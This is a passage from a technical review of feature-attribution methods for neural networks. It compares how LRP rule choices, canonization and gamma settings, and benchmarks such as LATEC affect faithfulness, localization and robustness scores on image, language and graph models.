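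No proof can settle that for every user, and the shared formula does not help. The formula alone guarantees that the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, but whether an unused feature scores zero depends on $v$, just as an LRP heatmap's response to the class depends on the signs of the shares. Members of a family are certain to have in common only the properties that follow from the part of the formula they all use.

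## Experiments that change the rule and hold the rest fixed

Proofs show where two rules must differ, but they rarely show how much the difference matters in a trained network. Researchers measure this by changing only the rule and keeping the model, inputs and metric fixed. Most of these experiments use convolutional image classifiers, though some recent ones cover language models and graph networks.

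### Uniform rules and composites

Early papers on LRP applied one rule to every layer. By 2019 many researchers had switched to composites because the heatmaps looked better. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) checked whether composites also did better on quantitative measures.

They tested two image classifiers. CaffeNet processed about 10,000 photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset, many of which show several kinds of object. VGG-16 processed the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, each labelled with one class. The metric was the share $\mu$ of positive relevance that falls inside the box around the object. A weighted version compares that share with the size of the box:

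$$\mu_w = \mu \cdot \frac{S_{\text{image}}}{S_{\text{box}}}$$

If a box covers a tenth of the image and contains 30% of the positive relevance, $\mu_w$ is 3. A box that covers 80% of the image and contains 90% of the positive relevance scores 1.125, so small objects dominate the weighted average. Localization is also weak evidence about an attribution unless the model uses the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues therefore covered either the object or its surroundings with average pixel values, and confirmed that the output fell more sharply when they covered the object.

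They tested four versions of the composite they recommend, two with alpha 1 and two with alpha 2 in the convolutional layers. In each pair, one version also uses a "flat" rule at the input, which spreads each neuron's relevance evenly over its inputs.

| Configuration | CaffeNet, $\mu_w$ | VGG-16, $\mu_w$ | VGG-16, $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, alpha 2, flat input rule | 2.716 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
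| Composite, alpha 2 | 2.475 | 1.797 | 0.693 |
| Composite, alpha 1 | 2.664 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Composite, alpha 1, flat input rule | 2.598 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 2.128 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| Alpha 2 in every layer | 1.843 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
| Alpha 1 in every layer | 1.486 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| Guided Backprop | 1.943 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
| Equal score for every pixel | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

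LRP-0 is the best of the uniform rules on CaffeNet and the worst on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the difference to depth. By their count VGG-16 has 21 layers and CaffeNet 13, and gradients in deep networks become so irregular that Gradient × Input, and therefore LRP-0, looks noisy. The images probably contribute too, because uniform alpha-beta rules respond weakly to the class. This lowers their scores on photographs with several kinds of object but matters much less when each image has one labelled class. The two experiments also used different software, so comparing them cannot separate these causes.

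Whatever the cause, the result of a comparison can depend on which LRP configuration is included. A new method that scored 1.5 on VGG-16 would beat uniform LRP-0 but lose to the other six configurations.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that using a composite matters more than tuning its parameters, and the CaffeNet results support this. Replacing a uniform alpha-beta rule with the corresponding composite raises the score by 0.63 for alpha 2 and 1.18 for alpha 1, while the four composites differ by at most 0.24. On VGG-16, however, the composite adds about 0.095 and changing alpha from 1 to 2 adds about 0.093, so the parameter matters about as much as the composite. The flat input rule adds a further 0.105 with alpha 2 and nothing with alpha 1.

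Without the weighting for box size, most of the composites' advantage on VGG-16 disappears. Three of the four composites score below both uniform alpha-beta rules and below Guided Backprop, a gradient method that discards negative gradients at each ReLU. Guided Backprop's heatmaps highlighted the same areas whichever class the researchers chose. Giving every pixel the same score yields 0.547, so the average box covers more than half the image, and a method can do well on the unweighted measure without locating anything precisely. The evidence that composites localize better on this network therefore comes mainly from small objects.

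### Canonization

Both of those networks lack batch normalization, which most later image classifiers include. A batch normalization layer rescales each neuron's value during training to keep the values in a stable range. Once training ends, its settings are fixed and it computes $s(z - \mu) + b$, where $\mu$ is now the stored average of the neuron's values, $s$ is a scale and $b$ is a shift. If the layer below computes $z = w^{\top}x + c$, one linear layer can do the work of both:

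$$s(w^{\top}x + c - \mu) + b = (s\,w)^{\top}x + \bigl(s(c-\mu) + b\bigr)$$

The merged network gives the same output as the original for every input, but LRP may give different scores. Suppose three inputs contribute 4, 1 and −3 to a neuron, and the normalization layer has a scale of −1, an average of 0 and a shift of 5. If the software passes relevance through the normalization layer unchanged, z-plus gives all of it to the first two inputs. After merging, the contributions are −4, −1 and 3, so only the third input receives any relevance.

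Merging is harder in architectures such as DenseNet, where a ReLU sits between the normalization layer and the convolution that follows it. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) solve this in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* by swapping the ReLU and the normalization layer. When the scale $s$ is positive, normalizing and then replacing negative values with zero gives the same result as raising every value below $\mu - b/s$ to that threshold and then normalizing. After the swap, the normalization layer is next to the convolution and can be merged with it.

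To measure the effect, Pahde and colleagues ran three LRP configurations on four pretrained networks, with and without canonization. The configurations were Excitation Backprop, which uses z-plus throughout, and the EpsilonPlus and EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 composites. The images came from 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The researchers measured faithfulness by blurring image regions in order of attribution and averaging the drop in the output, so higher scores are better. In each cell below, the first number is without canonization and the second is with it.

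| Network | Excitation Backprop | Alpha 2, beta 1 composite | Epsilon-plus composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.26 → 0.33 |

On EfficientNet-B0, the alpha 2, beta 1 composite leads epsilon-plus 0.29 to 0.28 without canonization, but with canonization it falls to last place, trailing epsilon-plus 0.20 to 0.30. The 0.01 lead may be noise, since the published table gives no margin of error for it. The 0.10 deficit is harder to dismiss. Pahde and colleagues conclude that alpha 2, beta 1 suits EfficientNets poorly, but their table supports that only for the canonized network.

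Canonization affects the other networks differently. It leaves ResNet-18's faithfulness scores unchanged to two decimals, but on DenseNet-121 it more than doubles the score of Excitation Backprop and shrinks the gap between the best and worst configurations from 0.11 to 0.02. A DenseNet study without canonization could therefore report a large difference between rules that is mostly due to the normalization layers.

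Canonization can even change the effect of a choice as small as the input-layer rule. In a second experiment, a network answered questions about computer-generated scenes, and the metric counted how many of the highest-scoring pixels lay on the relevant objects. Excitation Backprop and a custom LRP configuration both used z-plus and nominally differed only at the input layer. On complex questions, Excitation Backprop led 0.66 to 0.54 without canonization, but the custom configuration led 0.63 to 0.62 with it.

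### One network, six measures

Pahde and colleagues scored each configuration on several properties, which shows how much the choice of metric matters. These are the results for VGG-16 after canonization:

| Measure | Excitation Backprop | Alpha 2, beta 1 composite | Epsilon-plus composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness (higher is better) | 0.59 | **0.84** | 0.62 |
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.36 | **0.39** | **0.39** |
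| Localization by rank (higher is better) | **0.71** | 0.67 | **0.71** |
| Localization by mass (higher is better) | 0.70 | **0.77** | 0.71 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | **0.18** | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Random logit (lower is better) | 1.00 | 0.66 | **0.54** |

Every configuration comes first, or ties for first, on at least two measures. Even the two localization measures disagree about the alpha 2, beta 1 composite. It comes last on the rank version, which takes as many top-scoring pixels as the box contains and counts how many fall inside it, but first on the mass version, which divides the relevance inside the box by the total. The mass version's definition may partly explain this, because negative scores outside the box reduce the total and so raise the ratio, which favours a rule that produces many of them.

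The random-logit test compares the heatmap for the original class with one for another class chosen at random. Excitation Backprop scores 1.00, so its heatmaps for the two classes are nearly identical, as expected from the rank-one theorem for z-plus. The epsilon-plus composite scores 0.57 without canonization and 0.54 with it, because its dense layers keep contributions of both signs. Epsilon-plus scores 0.70 on ResNet-18, which has only one dense layer.

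A configuration whose heatmaps ignore the class thus ties for first place in localization by rank and wins on robustness. The localization score is expected because most of the photographs show a single object, and a heatmap that barely responds to the output is less likely to change when the input changes slightly. But someone who saw only the localization and robustness rows would choose the one configuration that does not distinguish between classes.

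The random-logit test has its own bias. Canonization raised DenseNet's scores on it, from 0.39 to 0.48 for epsilon-plus, while improving localization and faithfulness. Pahde and colleagues suggest that heatmaps that concentrate on the object resemble each other more across classes, so they advise reading this metric with caution too.

### A grid of gamma settings

Predefined composites cover only a few points in the family. For a denser sample, Pahde and colleagues took a VGG-13 network with batch normalization and applied the gamma rule throughout. They divided the layers into four groups: convolutions 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10, and the dense layers at the end. Each group could have its own $\gamma$ from the values 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 10. With and without canonization, this makes

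$$2 \times 6^4 = 2592$$

configurations.

The best value of $\gamma$ depended on the layer and the metric. Robustness depended mainly on $\gamma$ in the first three convolutions and hardly at all on the other groups. The random-logit score depended mostly on the dense layers, which agrees with the VGG-16 results above. For faithfulness, canonization strongly affected which $\gamma$ worked best in the first three convolutions. Faithfulness, localization and complexity each had a different best configuration, and the resulting heatmaps were visibly different, although a high $\gamma$ in the early layers seemed to work best on all three measures.

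This last result is the closest to a general recommendation, but it comes from one network. The plots also show averages. For example, Pahde and colleagues scored a $\gamma$ of 0.25 in the first group by averaging over all 216 combinations in the other three. If a high $\gamma$ in the early layers helped a great deal when the dense layers used 0 and did harm when they used 10, the average could show a small benefit that no actual configuration has. These averages show how sensitive the family is to a setting, but not which member a new method would have to beat.

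### When gamma decides whether LRP wins

The next experiment puts LRP in a contest with other methods and shows how a small change in $\gamma$ can alter the outcome. Rao and colleagues arranged four confidently classified images of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid. Unlike the test with disconnected classification heads, this one lets the whole grid influence the output. The score is the fraction of positive attribution that falls on the image whose class the method is explaining:

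$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^{+}(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p \in x_j} A^{+}(p)}$$

Here $A^{+}(p)$ is the positive attribution of pixel $p$, and $x_i$ is the image of interest. An attribution spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25. Rao and colleagues generated 2,000 attributions per method and tested seven networks, with VGG19 and ResNet152 as the main examples.

Their first LRP configuration used epsilon in the dense layers, z-plus in the convolutions and a special rule for bounded inputs in the first layer. It did better than every other method. They then replaced z-plus with the gamma rule and tried $\gamma$ at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.25. LRP localized poorly with $\gamma$ at 0.01 or below, especially when it traced relevance all the way back to the pixels. At 0.1 and 0.25 it localized well, at every depth they tested and on both main networks.

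On this metric, the usual setting, $\gamma = 0.25$, gives roughly the same result as z-plus, even though the two can score an individual input quite differently. A study that used $\gamma = 0.01$ to represent the family would reach the opposite conclusion about LRP. Rao and colleagues say that LRP can outperform all the other methods, but only with carefully chosen rules and parameters.

The high scores are also weaker evidence of a good explanation than they appear. Rao and colleagues think the scores come from preserving signs. Epsilon already separates the four images well at the last convolutional layer. A rule that suppresses negative contributions below that layer keeps positive relevance positive on its way to the pixels, so the separation survives. The score therefore depends largely on the layers near the output and is little evidence that the method explains the earlier ones. The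 score also counts only positive attribution, which suits rules that favour positive contributions.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Rao and colleagues also noticed that studies often apply different methods at different depths of the network. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients and enlarges the result to image size, so it explains only the small part of the network above that layer. Integrated Gradients normally goes back to the pixels and has to explain the whole network.

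To compare the methods fairly, the researchers split each network in two, treated the lower part as fixed preprocessing, and used every method to explain the same upper part. They repeated this with the split at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer, and later at all depths.

At the input, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input put almost as much positive attribution outside the correct image as random scattering would. At the last convolutional layer, both localized about as well as Grad-CAM, which did poorly when applied to early layers. Much of the apparent gap between these methods therefore came from the layer at which each was applied. The exception was LRP in its z-plus configuration, which scored highly throughout the network.

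The researchers also tried a simple form of post-processing. They blurred the Integrated Gradients heatmaps for VGG19 with a kernel 257 pixels wide, on grids of 448 × 448 pixels. The blurred heatmaps at the input layer localized better than Grad-CAM did at the last layer. Blurring also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' localization scores from 0.3 to 0.78, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same images.

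The same blur improved Gradient × Input on VGG19 but not on ResNet networks. The benefit also disappeared when Rao and colleagues tested a version of VGG19 with batch normalization, which the original lacks. They suggest that normalization centres the activations around zero, which makes the signs of individual contributions close to random and leaves much of the evidence in the biases. A setting that helps on one architecture may therefore be useless on a closely related one, so the description of a configuration should include depth and post-processing as well as the rule.

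### Disagreement about the right gamma

More recent work has not settled on a value for $\gamma$. Binder and colleagues removed pixels from 1,000 ImageNet images in order of relevance, using ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-S and the vision transformer SwinV2-T. Faithfulness deteriorated when $\gamma$ was too low or when $\beta$ in the alpha-beta rule was too high. In their example heatmaps for SwinV2-T, a $\gamma$ of 10 is too low and 1,000 is appropriate. Pahde and colleagues searched values of $\gamma$ only up to 10.

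*HiLRP* (2026), a method for vision transformers, uses 0.25 almost everywhere and needs an even lower value in the convolutional layers of networks that mix convolution and attention. For VMamba, an image model that scans the picture in sequence instead of using attention, *MambaLIFT* (2026) chose 0.15 for its own method and 0.25 for a competing one. The preferred values in these papers differ by a factor of several thousand.

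Part of the disagreement comes from the two versions of the gamma rule. Binder and colleagues boost positive contributions, while *HiLRP* boosts positive weights. The difference matters in transformers because their activations are often negative. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 and two inputs with positive weights. One has a positive activation and contributes 4, and the other has a negative activation and contributes −3. *HiLRP* boosts both contributions, while Binder and colleagues boost only the first.

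| Version of the gamma rule | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosts positive contributions | 4, −3 | 1.6, −0.6 | 1.001, −0.001 |
| Boosts positive weights | 4, −3 | 4, −3 | 4, −3 |

In this example, $\gamma$ has no effect on the second version because it scales both contributions equally. Identifying a configuration therefore requires both the formula and the value of $\gamma$.

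The papers also chose their values for different purposes. *HiLRP* treats $\gamma$ as a trade-off between clean heatmaps and a balance of positive and negative evidence, and reports that relevance is conserved at any value. *MambaLIFT* used calibration images to pick the best-performing value from a predefined grid, then kept it fixed for the test images so that they could not influence the choice. *MambaLIFT* also ran a separate search for the competing LRP method, which matters for a fair tuning budget.

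*EVO-LRP* replaces the grid with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly samples settings and concentrates on the more successful ones. It used 64 images to tune a separate parameter for each trainable layer of VGG-16. The paper reports a faithfulness of 1.46 for the tuned alpha-beta rule, but it defines faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1. The tuned epsilon rule reached only 0.058, compared with 0.086 for LRP-0, although a search that included very small values of $\varepsilon$ should have come close to LRP-0's score. Searching per layer is reasonable, but these numbers are poor evidence for how much it gains.

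### Attention rules in language models

In a transformer, the main new choice is how to treat attention. An attention layer computes a weighted sum of vectors called values, one for each token (a word or part of a word). The weights come from a softmax, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Each term in the sum is a weight times a value, and both depend on the input. The usual LRP rules for linear layers do not cover such products.

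The older solution treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance to the values. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides it equally. If a weight of 0.9 multiplies a value of 2, and the product has a relevance of 1.8, the older rule gives the value 1.8. AttnLRP gives 0.9 to the value and 0.9 to the weight. The weight's share then has to pass through the softmax, for which AttnLRP uses Gradient × Input. For a softmax with inputs $x_j$, outputs $s_j$ and output relevances $R_j$, that works out as

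$$R_j^{\text{in}} = x_j\Bigl(R_j - s_j\sum_i R_i\Bigr)$$

This step does not conserve relevance. For example, when all the inputs are zero, the weights are still positive but the inputs receive no relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares this lost relevance to the relevance that a bias absorbs in an ordinary layer.

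The experiment tests the two treatments on subject-verb agreement. A language model chooses between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and each method explains the difference between the two output scores. The correct explanation is the verb's subject, which a parser identified in about 29,000 real sentences. Both LRP variants use the epsilon rule for linear layers, so they differ only in how they handle products and the softmax. The comparison also includes ALTI-Logit, which is not an LRP method. It splits the output into contributions from each block of the network and traces the attention blocks' share back to the tokens.

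The table gives the mean reciprocal rank. A method scores 1 if it ranks a token from the subject first, ½ if its highest-ranked subject token comes second, and so on.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient | Gradient × Input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | – | 0.637 | 0.705 | **0.718** | 0.316 | 0.149 |
| BERT-large | – | 0.521 | **0.580** | 0.551 | 0.249 | 0.149 |
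| GPT-2 small | **0.808** | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.551 | 0.353 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2 XL | **0.852** | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.546 | 0.408 | 0.360 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.623 | 0.533 | **0.814** | 0.366 | 0.407 | 0.326 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.557 | 0.622 | **0.764** | 0.311 | 0.413 | 0.326 |

AttnLRP beats LRP by 0.28 and 0.14 on the Llama models but loses to it by 0.07 and 0.10 on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues say they do not yet understand why, given that the architectures have mostly similar components. Without an explanation, nobody can predict which variant will do better on a seventh model, so a comparison set for language models needs both. The plain gradient is just as unpredictable, since it narrowly wins on BERT-base but does about as well as random scores on Llama.

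Two other findings in the study give reason for caution about metrics. One of its four metrics checks the sign of each score and expects positive values only on the subject. Gradient × Input did best on this metric, scoring between 0.50 and 0.61, while random scores reached 0.50 and AttnLRP stayed below 0.42. Arras and colleagues conclude that the metric's assumption about signs is wrong. They also found that an earlier benchmark had marked the first subject in each sentence as correct, even when it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small was about 0.60 with that error and 0.81 on the new data. This difference is larger than most gaps between methods in the table.

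Which attention rule performs best depends on how quality is measured. In earlier work, AttnLRP did better on tests that insert or delete parts of the input in order of relevance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* instead used the change in output when a single token is removed, and found that sending no relevance through the softmax worked better.

Attribution rules can also score about the same and give different explanations. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that AttnLRP gives no relevance to positional encodings, the part of a transformer's input that represents the location of each token or image patch. In perturbation tests on vision transformers, heatmaps made only from the relevance of these encodings scored about as well as AttnLRP, but they covered whole objects and showed clearer spatial structure. Someone choosing members of the family by score alone could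 treat the two as interchangeable.

### Rules on graph networks

On graphs, the ranking of the rules changes again. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* compared epsilon, gamma, alpha-beta and z-plus on artificial gene networks with a planted signal. In three of the four tests, the signal involved several connected genes: a hub with its neighbours, a pathway, or a cascade whose activity increases from start to end. In the fourth, the "needle", the whole signal was in one gene.

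Epsilon and gamma did clearly better than alpha-beta and z-plus on the three connected patterns. They always ranked a correct gene first and put about 93–98% of the relevance on the correct genes. Alpha-beta and z-plus ranked a correct gene first only about 60–64% of the time and put about 55–67% of the relevance on the correct genes. All four rules did poorly on the needle, ranking a correct gene first in about 27–33% of cases.

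This is nearly the reverse of the grid experiment on images, where z-plus did well and the rule with no preference for positive contributions did badly. Of these rules, only gamma did well in both experiments, and on images it needed a value of at least 0.1. That makes it a sensible candidate for a comparison set, but two studies are too few to call it a safe representative of the family.

The size of the gap between rules is also uncertain, because results from two runs with nominally the same rule differ by almost as much as those from the best and worst rules within one run. In the paper's main comparison of four explanation methods, LRP with epsilon put 72% of its attribution on the correct genes in the pathway test and 77% in the cascade test, far below the figures from the rule comparison. In the needle test it ranked the right gene first 70% of the time, more than twice the rate in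 the rule comparison. The networks seem to have differed, since accuracy on the needle task was perfect in one experiment and about 80% in the other, and the measures of relevance may differ slightly too.

The researchers used epsilon for everything that followed, including a breast cancer classifier trained on 1,222 samples, where they measured how strongly each method concentrated its scores around four known cancer genes. The ratios were 1.6 to 2.9 for LRP and 4.4 to 11.2 for Integrated Gradients. The paper therefore describes LRP as intermediate, but this result is for LRP with epsilon. Gamma had performed just as well on the artificial data, and the breast cancer results do not show whether it would have come closer to Integrated Gradients.

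## Large benchmarks and the members they include

An experiment that varies the rule shows how much the members of one family can differ. Broad benchmarks cover many families but usually test each method in only one configuration. They can show which members of a family get similar results, and their lists of methods show which members researchers choose to represent a family.

### How LATEC ranks 17 methods

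One of the largest benchmarks is LATEC, which Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) present in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. They tested 17 methods on images, three-dimensional volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds, with three datasets for each type of input. For each dataset, they used two networks that the paper classes as convolutional (CNNs) and one transformer.

Fourteen of the methods run on any network. They include LRP, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input. The other three use a transformer's attention weights. That makes 45 pairs of method and network for each image or volume dataset. Each point cloud dataset has only 36, because Klein and colleagues did not adapt Grad-CAM and its two relatives to point clouds. The total is 378 pairs, and scoring each pair with 20 metrics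 gives 7,560 combinations.

Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity. The metrics have different scales and their scores can be very skewed, so Klein and colleagues used ranks. For each combination they scored 50 inputs, standardized the scores and took the median. They averaged the medians over the networks and datasets for one type of input and ranked the methods on each metric. The final table gives the mean, median and standard deviation of a method's ranks within each category.

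The standard deviation matters because the metrics often disagree. Klein and colleagues tested whether a method's ranks on images varied less from metric to metric than random ranks would. They usually did for KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP (which averages DeepLIFT over several reference inputs), but in only about 27% of cases for DeepLIFT, Gradient × Input, occlusion and ScoreCAM (a relative of Grad-CAM). DeepLIFT, for example, comes second on one faithfulness metric for images and 14th on another, so its average rank describes neither result.

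Some of the disagreement arises because some metrics work like one of the methods they evaluate. Occlusion ranks third on region perturbation, which covers whole patches of the image as occlusion does. On insertion, deletion and pixel-flipping, which change a few pixels at a time, it ranks 12th, 15th and 16th.

Klein and colleagues also tabulated 18 earlier studies, all on images. The plain gradient, Gradient × Input, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients recur, but the table has few entries for other methods, especially attention methods. Grad-CAM does well in some studies and badly in others. Expected Gradients, which LATEC names as consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness, appears in none of the 18.

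Some of those studies included Integrated Gradients, but LATEC's results on images suggest that it is a poor substitute for its close relative Expected Gradients. Integrated Gradients ranks first on two robustness metrics and between 11th and 13th on the other four. Expected Gradients ranks first on three of those four and between sixth and ninth on the remaining robustness metrics. On complexity, Integrated Gradients ranks third and Expected Gradients ranks last.

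The praise for Expected Gradients also needs qualifying, because its average faithfulness rank on point clouds is 8.0 out of 14, behind seven other methods. When only the two CNNs are counted, it ranks last of 11.

### Which relatives rank alike

Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input and DeepLIFT rank very similarly in LATEC. Their average robustness ranks on images are 8.3, 9.8 and 9.3, and their complexity ranks are 3.0, 4.3 and 2.0. Klein and colleagues find this notable because the three methods use different calculations.

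The choice of reference input probably explains much of it. LATEC sets the reference to zero for both Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number $t$ multiplies every neuron's weighted input by $t$, so the same neurons stay active and the gradient doesn't change. The gradient is then constant along the path from zero to $x$, and Integrated Gradients reduces to

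$$\phi_i = x_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(tx)}{\partial x_i}\,dt = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is Gradient × Input. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) cites a result by Ancona and colleagues that DeepLIFT's rescale rule gives the same scores under the same conditions. Real networks have biases, so the three methods are only approximately equal in them.

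With a different reference input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT would change, but Gradient × Input would stay the same. The similarity is therefore a finding about these three configurations only. A reference of zero can also represent different colours in different datasets. LATEC shifts the colours of its aerial photographs so that zero is an average colour, but it lists no such shift for its retina scans, where zero would be black.

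Methods with similar averages can also differ widely on a single metric. On the deletion metric for images, DeepLIFT ranks second, Gradient × Input fifth and Integrated Gradients 14th, so a study that used only deletion could not use one of them to represent the other two.

The Shapley-value methods are further apart, with average robustness ranks on images of 4.2 for Expected Gradients, 7.7 for DeepLIFT SHAP and 14.5 for KernelSHAP. Klein and colleagues found no correlation between the methods' ranks, and recommend running several SHAP methods rather than picking one and expecting the others to give similar results.

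This is sensible advice, but LATEC's settings probably exaggerate the gap. KernelSHAP estimates its scores with a regression on altered copies of the input, and LATEC used 10 copies per explanation. A 224 × 224 image divided into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels has 196 blocks to score, and 10 evaluations can't determine 196 unknown values. Estimates from so few random copies will also vary between runs, which hurts robustness. LIME had the same sample size, and its average robustness rank on images is also 14.5. The regression procedure the two methods share seems to matter more in this benchmark than KernelSHAP's link to the Shapley formula.

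The type of input changes the picture again. These are the faithfulness ranks on the CNNs alone, where a half means a tie:

| Method | Images (of 14) | Volumes (of 14) | Point clouds (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Gradient × Input | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| DeepLIFT | 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 5.5 | 11 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| KernelSHAP | 13 | 9.5 | 7 |

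Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP rank within two places of each other on faithfulness in every column, so most of the spread comes from KernelSHAP, which even ranks above both on point clouds. But the two methods are further apart on complexity, where DeepLIFT SHAP ranks seventh on images and Expected Gradients 17th.

Because LATEC reports ranks, including several near-duplicates from one family can lower the ranks of methods outside it. Suppose Integrated Gradients scores 0.70 on some metric, LRP 0.60 and Grad-CAM 0.50, which puts LRP second. Adding DeepLIFT at 0.71 and Gradient × Input at 0.69 moves LRP to fourth, although its score hasn't changed.

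### LRP's low rank for faithfulness

LATEC uses one configuration of LRP for each kind of architecture. On the CNNs, Klein and colleagues applied the epsilon rule (ε = 0.0001) to linear layers and the gamma rule (γ = 0.25) to convolutions, pooling and batch normalization. On the transformers, they applied the z-plus rule, which they call the 0⁺ rule, to every layer. They tuned all methods by eye on five inputs per dataset and argue that this avoids biasing the metrics.

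| Input | Faithfulness, CNNs | Faithfulness, transformers | Robustness, CNNs | Robustness, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 11.5 of 14 | 16.5 of 17 | 2 of 14 | 14 of 17 |
| Volumes | 12 of 14 | 13 of 17 | 12.5 of 14 | 14 of 17 |
| Point clouds | 5 of 11 | 13.5 of 14 | 4.5 of 11 | 4 of 14 |

The main table combines results from CNNs and a transformer, giving LRP an average robustness rank of 11.2 on images. LRP was in a three-way tie for first place on the CNNs but did poorly on the transformer, where LATEC used a different rule. Because the rule and the architecture changed together, LATEC cannot separate their effects.

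LRP ranks between 11th and 16th on 10 of the 11 faithfulness metrics for images. It ranks first on the other, sufficiency, which checks whether inputs with similar heatmaps get the same predicted label. That first place means little because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a sample of 50 or 100 images will almost never contain even five with the same label, as Klein and colleagues note.

Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their result contradicts earlier findings of high faithfulness for LRP, although it agrees with work by Chefer and colleagues. They say LRP performs poorly on transformers because it fails to conserve relevance there. They think that only z-plus works on these networks and that it biases the scores, so they recommend a different method that uses relevance to filter attention weights. AttnLRP, published the same year, shows that z-plus is not the only option.

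They attribute LRP's generally low faithfulness to its sparse heatmaps. If only a few pixels receive relevance, some important ones will be missing, and small changes to the input can quickly alter which pixels are included. It is plausible that sparse heatmaps miss important pixels, but sensitivity to small input changes would also mean low robustness, which doesn't fit the CNN results on images.

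They also concede that the choice of rule affects how many pixels receive relevance, but say that it would need tuning for each input. They report no experiment to support this. In the work of Pahde and colleagues, switching composites for a whole network made the heatmaps much sparser, which suggests that tuning for each input is unnecessary.

In an appendix to the LATEC paper, Klein and colleagues tested whether settings affect the metrics. They tried three combinations of settings each for Expected Gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on ImageNet, and most tests found no significant difference. The exception was the amount of noise in Expected Gradients, which significantly changed both its complexity and its robustness. This leaves some doubt about the robustness rank of Expected Gradients, the method they favour. They did not test LRP or KernelSHAP this way, so the appendix doesn't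 show whether the low ranks of those methods would hold under other settings.

Two other decisions by Klein and colleagues could affect LRP in particular. They kept only positive attributions for every method, because Grad-CAM and attention methods produce no negative ones. This removes any evidence against the class from LRP's heatmaps before scoring. They also assigned a propagation rule to the batch normalization layers, which implies that they did not merge these layers into adjacent ones. Pahde and colleagues found that merging affects LRP's faithfulness on EfficientNet-B0, one of LATEC's two CNNs for images.

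LATEC shows only that one LRP composite with common settings does poorly on most faithfulness metrics for ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, and that uniform z-plus does poorly on a vision transformer. LRP's best configuration could rank just as low or much higher. LATEC argues that a few metrics are too small a sample to judge faithfulness. By the same reasoning, one configuration per architecture is too small a sample to judge LRP.

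### Whether the pattern holds on other data

Klein and colleagues report that the ranks of attribution methods carry over fairly well between datasets and architectures within one type of input, although those of LRP and the Grad-CAM methods carry over less well between architectures. However, *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) tested attribution methods on eight image datasets of varying size and found that a metric's results on one dataset do not necessarily hold on another.

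The two findings conflict less than they appear to. LATEC averages ranks over many metrics, which smooths out differences that show up on any single metric. Klein and colleagues also limit their claim to data whose dimensions and characteristics are not too distinct, while Gevaert and colleagues deliberately varied the dimensions.

Gevaert and colleagues also compared two close relatives, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, their name for DeepLIFT SHAP. DeepSHAP has the stronger theoretical basis but takes more computation because it needs a calculation for each reference input. Which method did better depended on the dataset, so Gevaert and colleagues recommend a separate benchmark for each use case. LATEC's CNN results also vary by type of input, with DeepLIFT SHAP ahead on images and DeepLIFT on volumes and point clouds.

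Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on 24 metrics in *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction*. Six of the metrics were for plausibility, which is how well a heatmap matches clinically relevant anatomy such as the tumour. Their network, a three-dimensional DenseNet-121, predicted the risk of recurrence from CT and PET scans. They trained it on 488 patients and tested it on 163.

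The 13 methods are LATEC's attribution methods except LRP, and the paper gives no reason for leaving LRP out. Testing LRP fairly would have taken some work, because its faithfulness on DenseNet-121 depended heavily on canonization in the tests by Pahde and colleagues.

These are the average ranks out of 13 for the same six relatives:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Plausibility |
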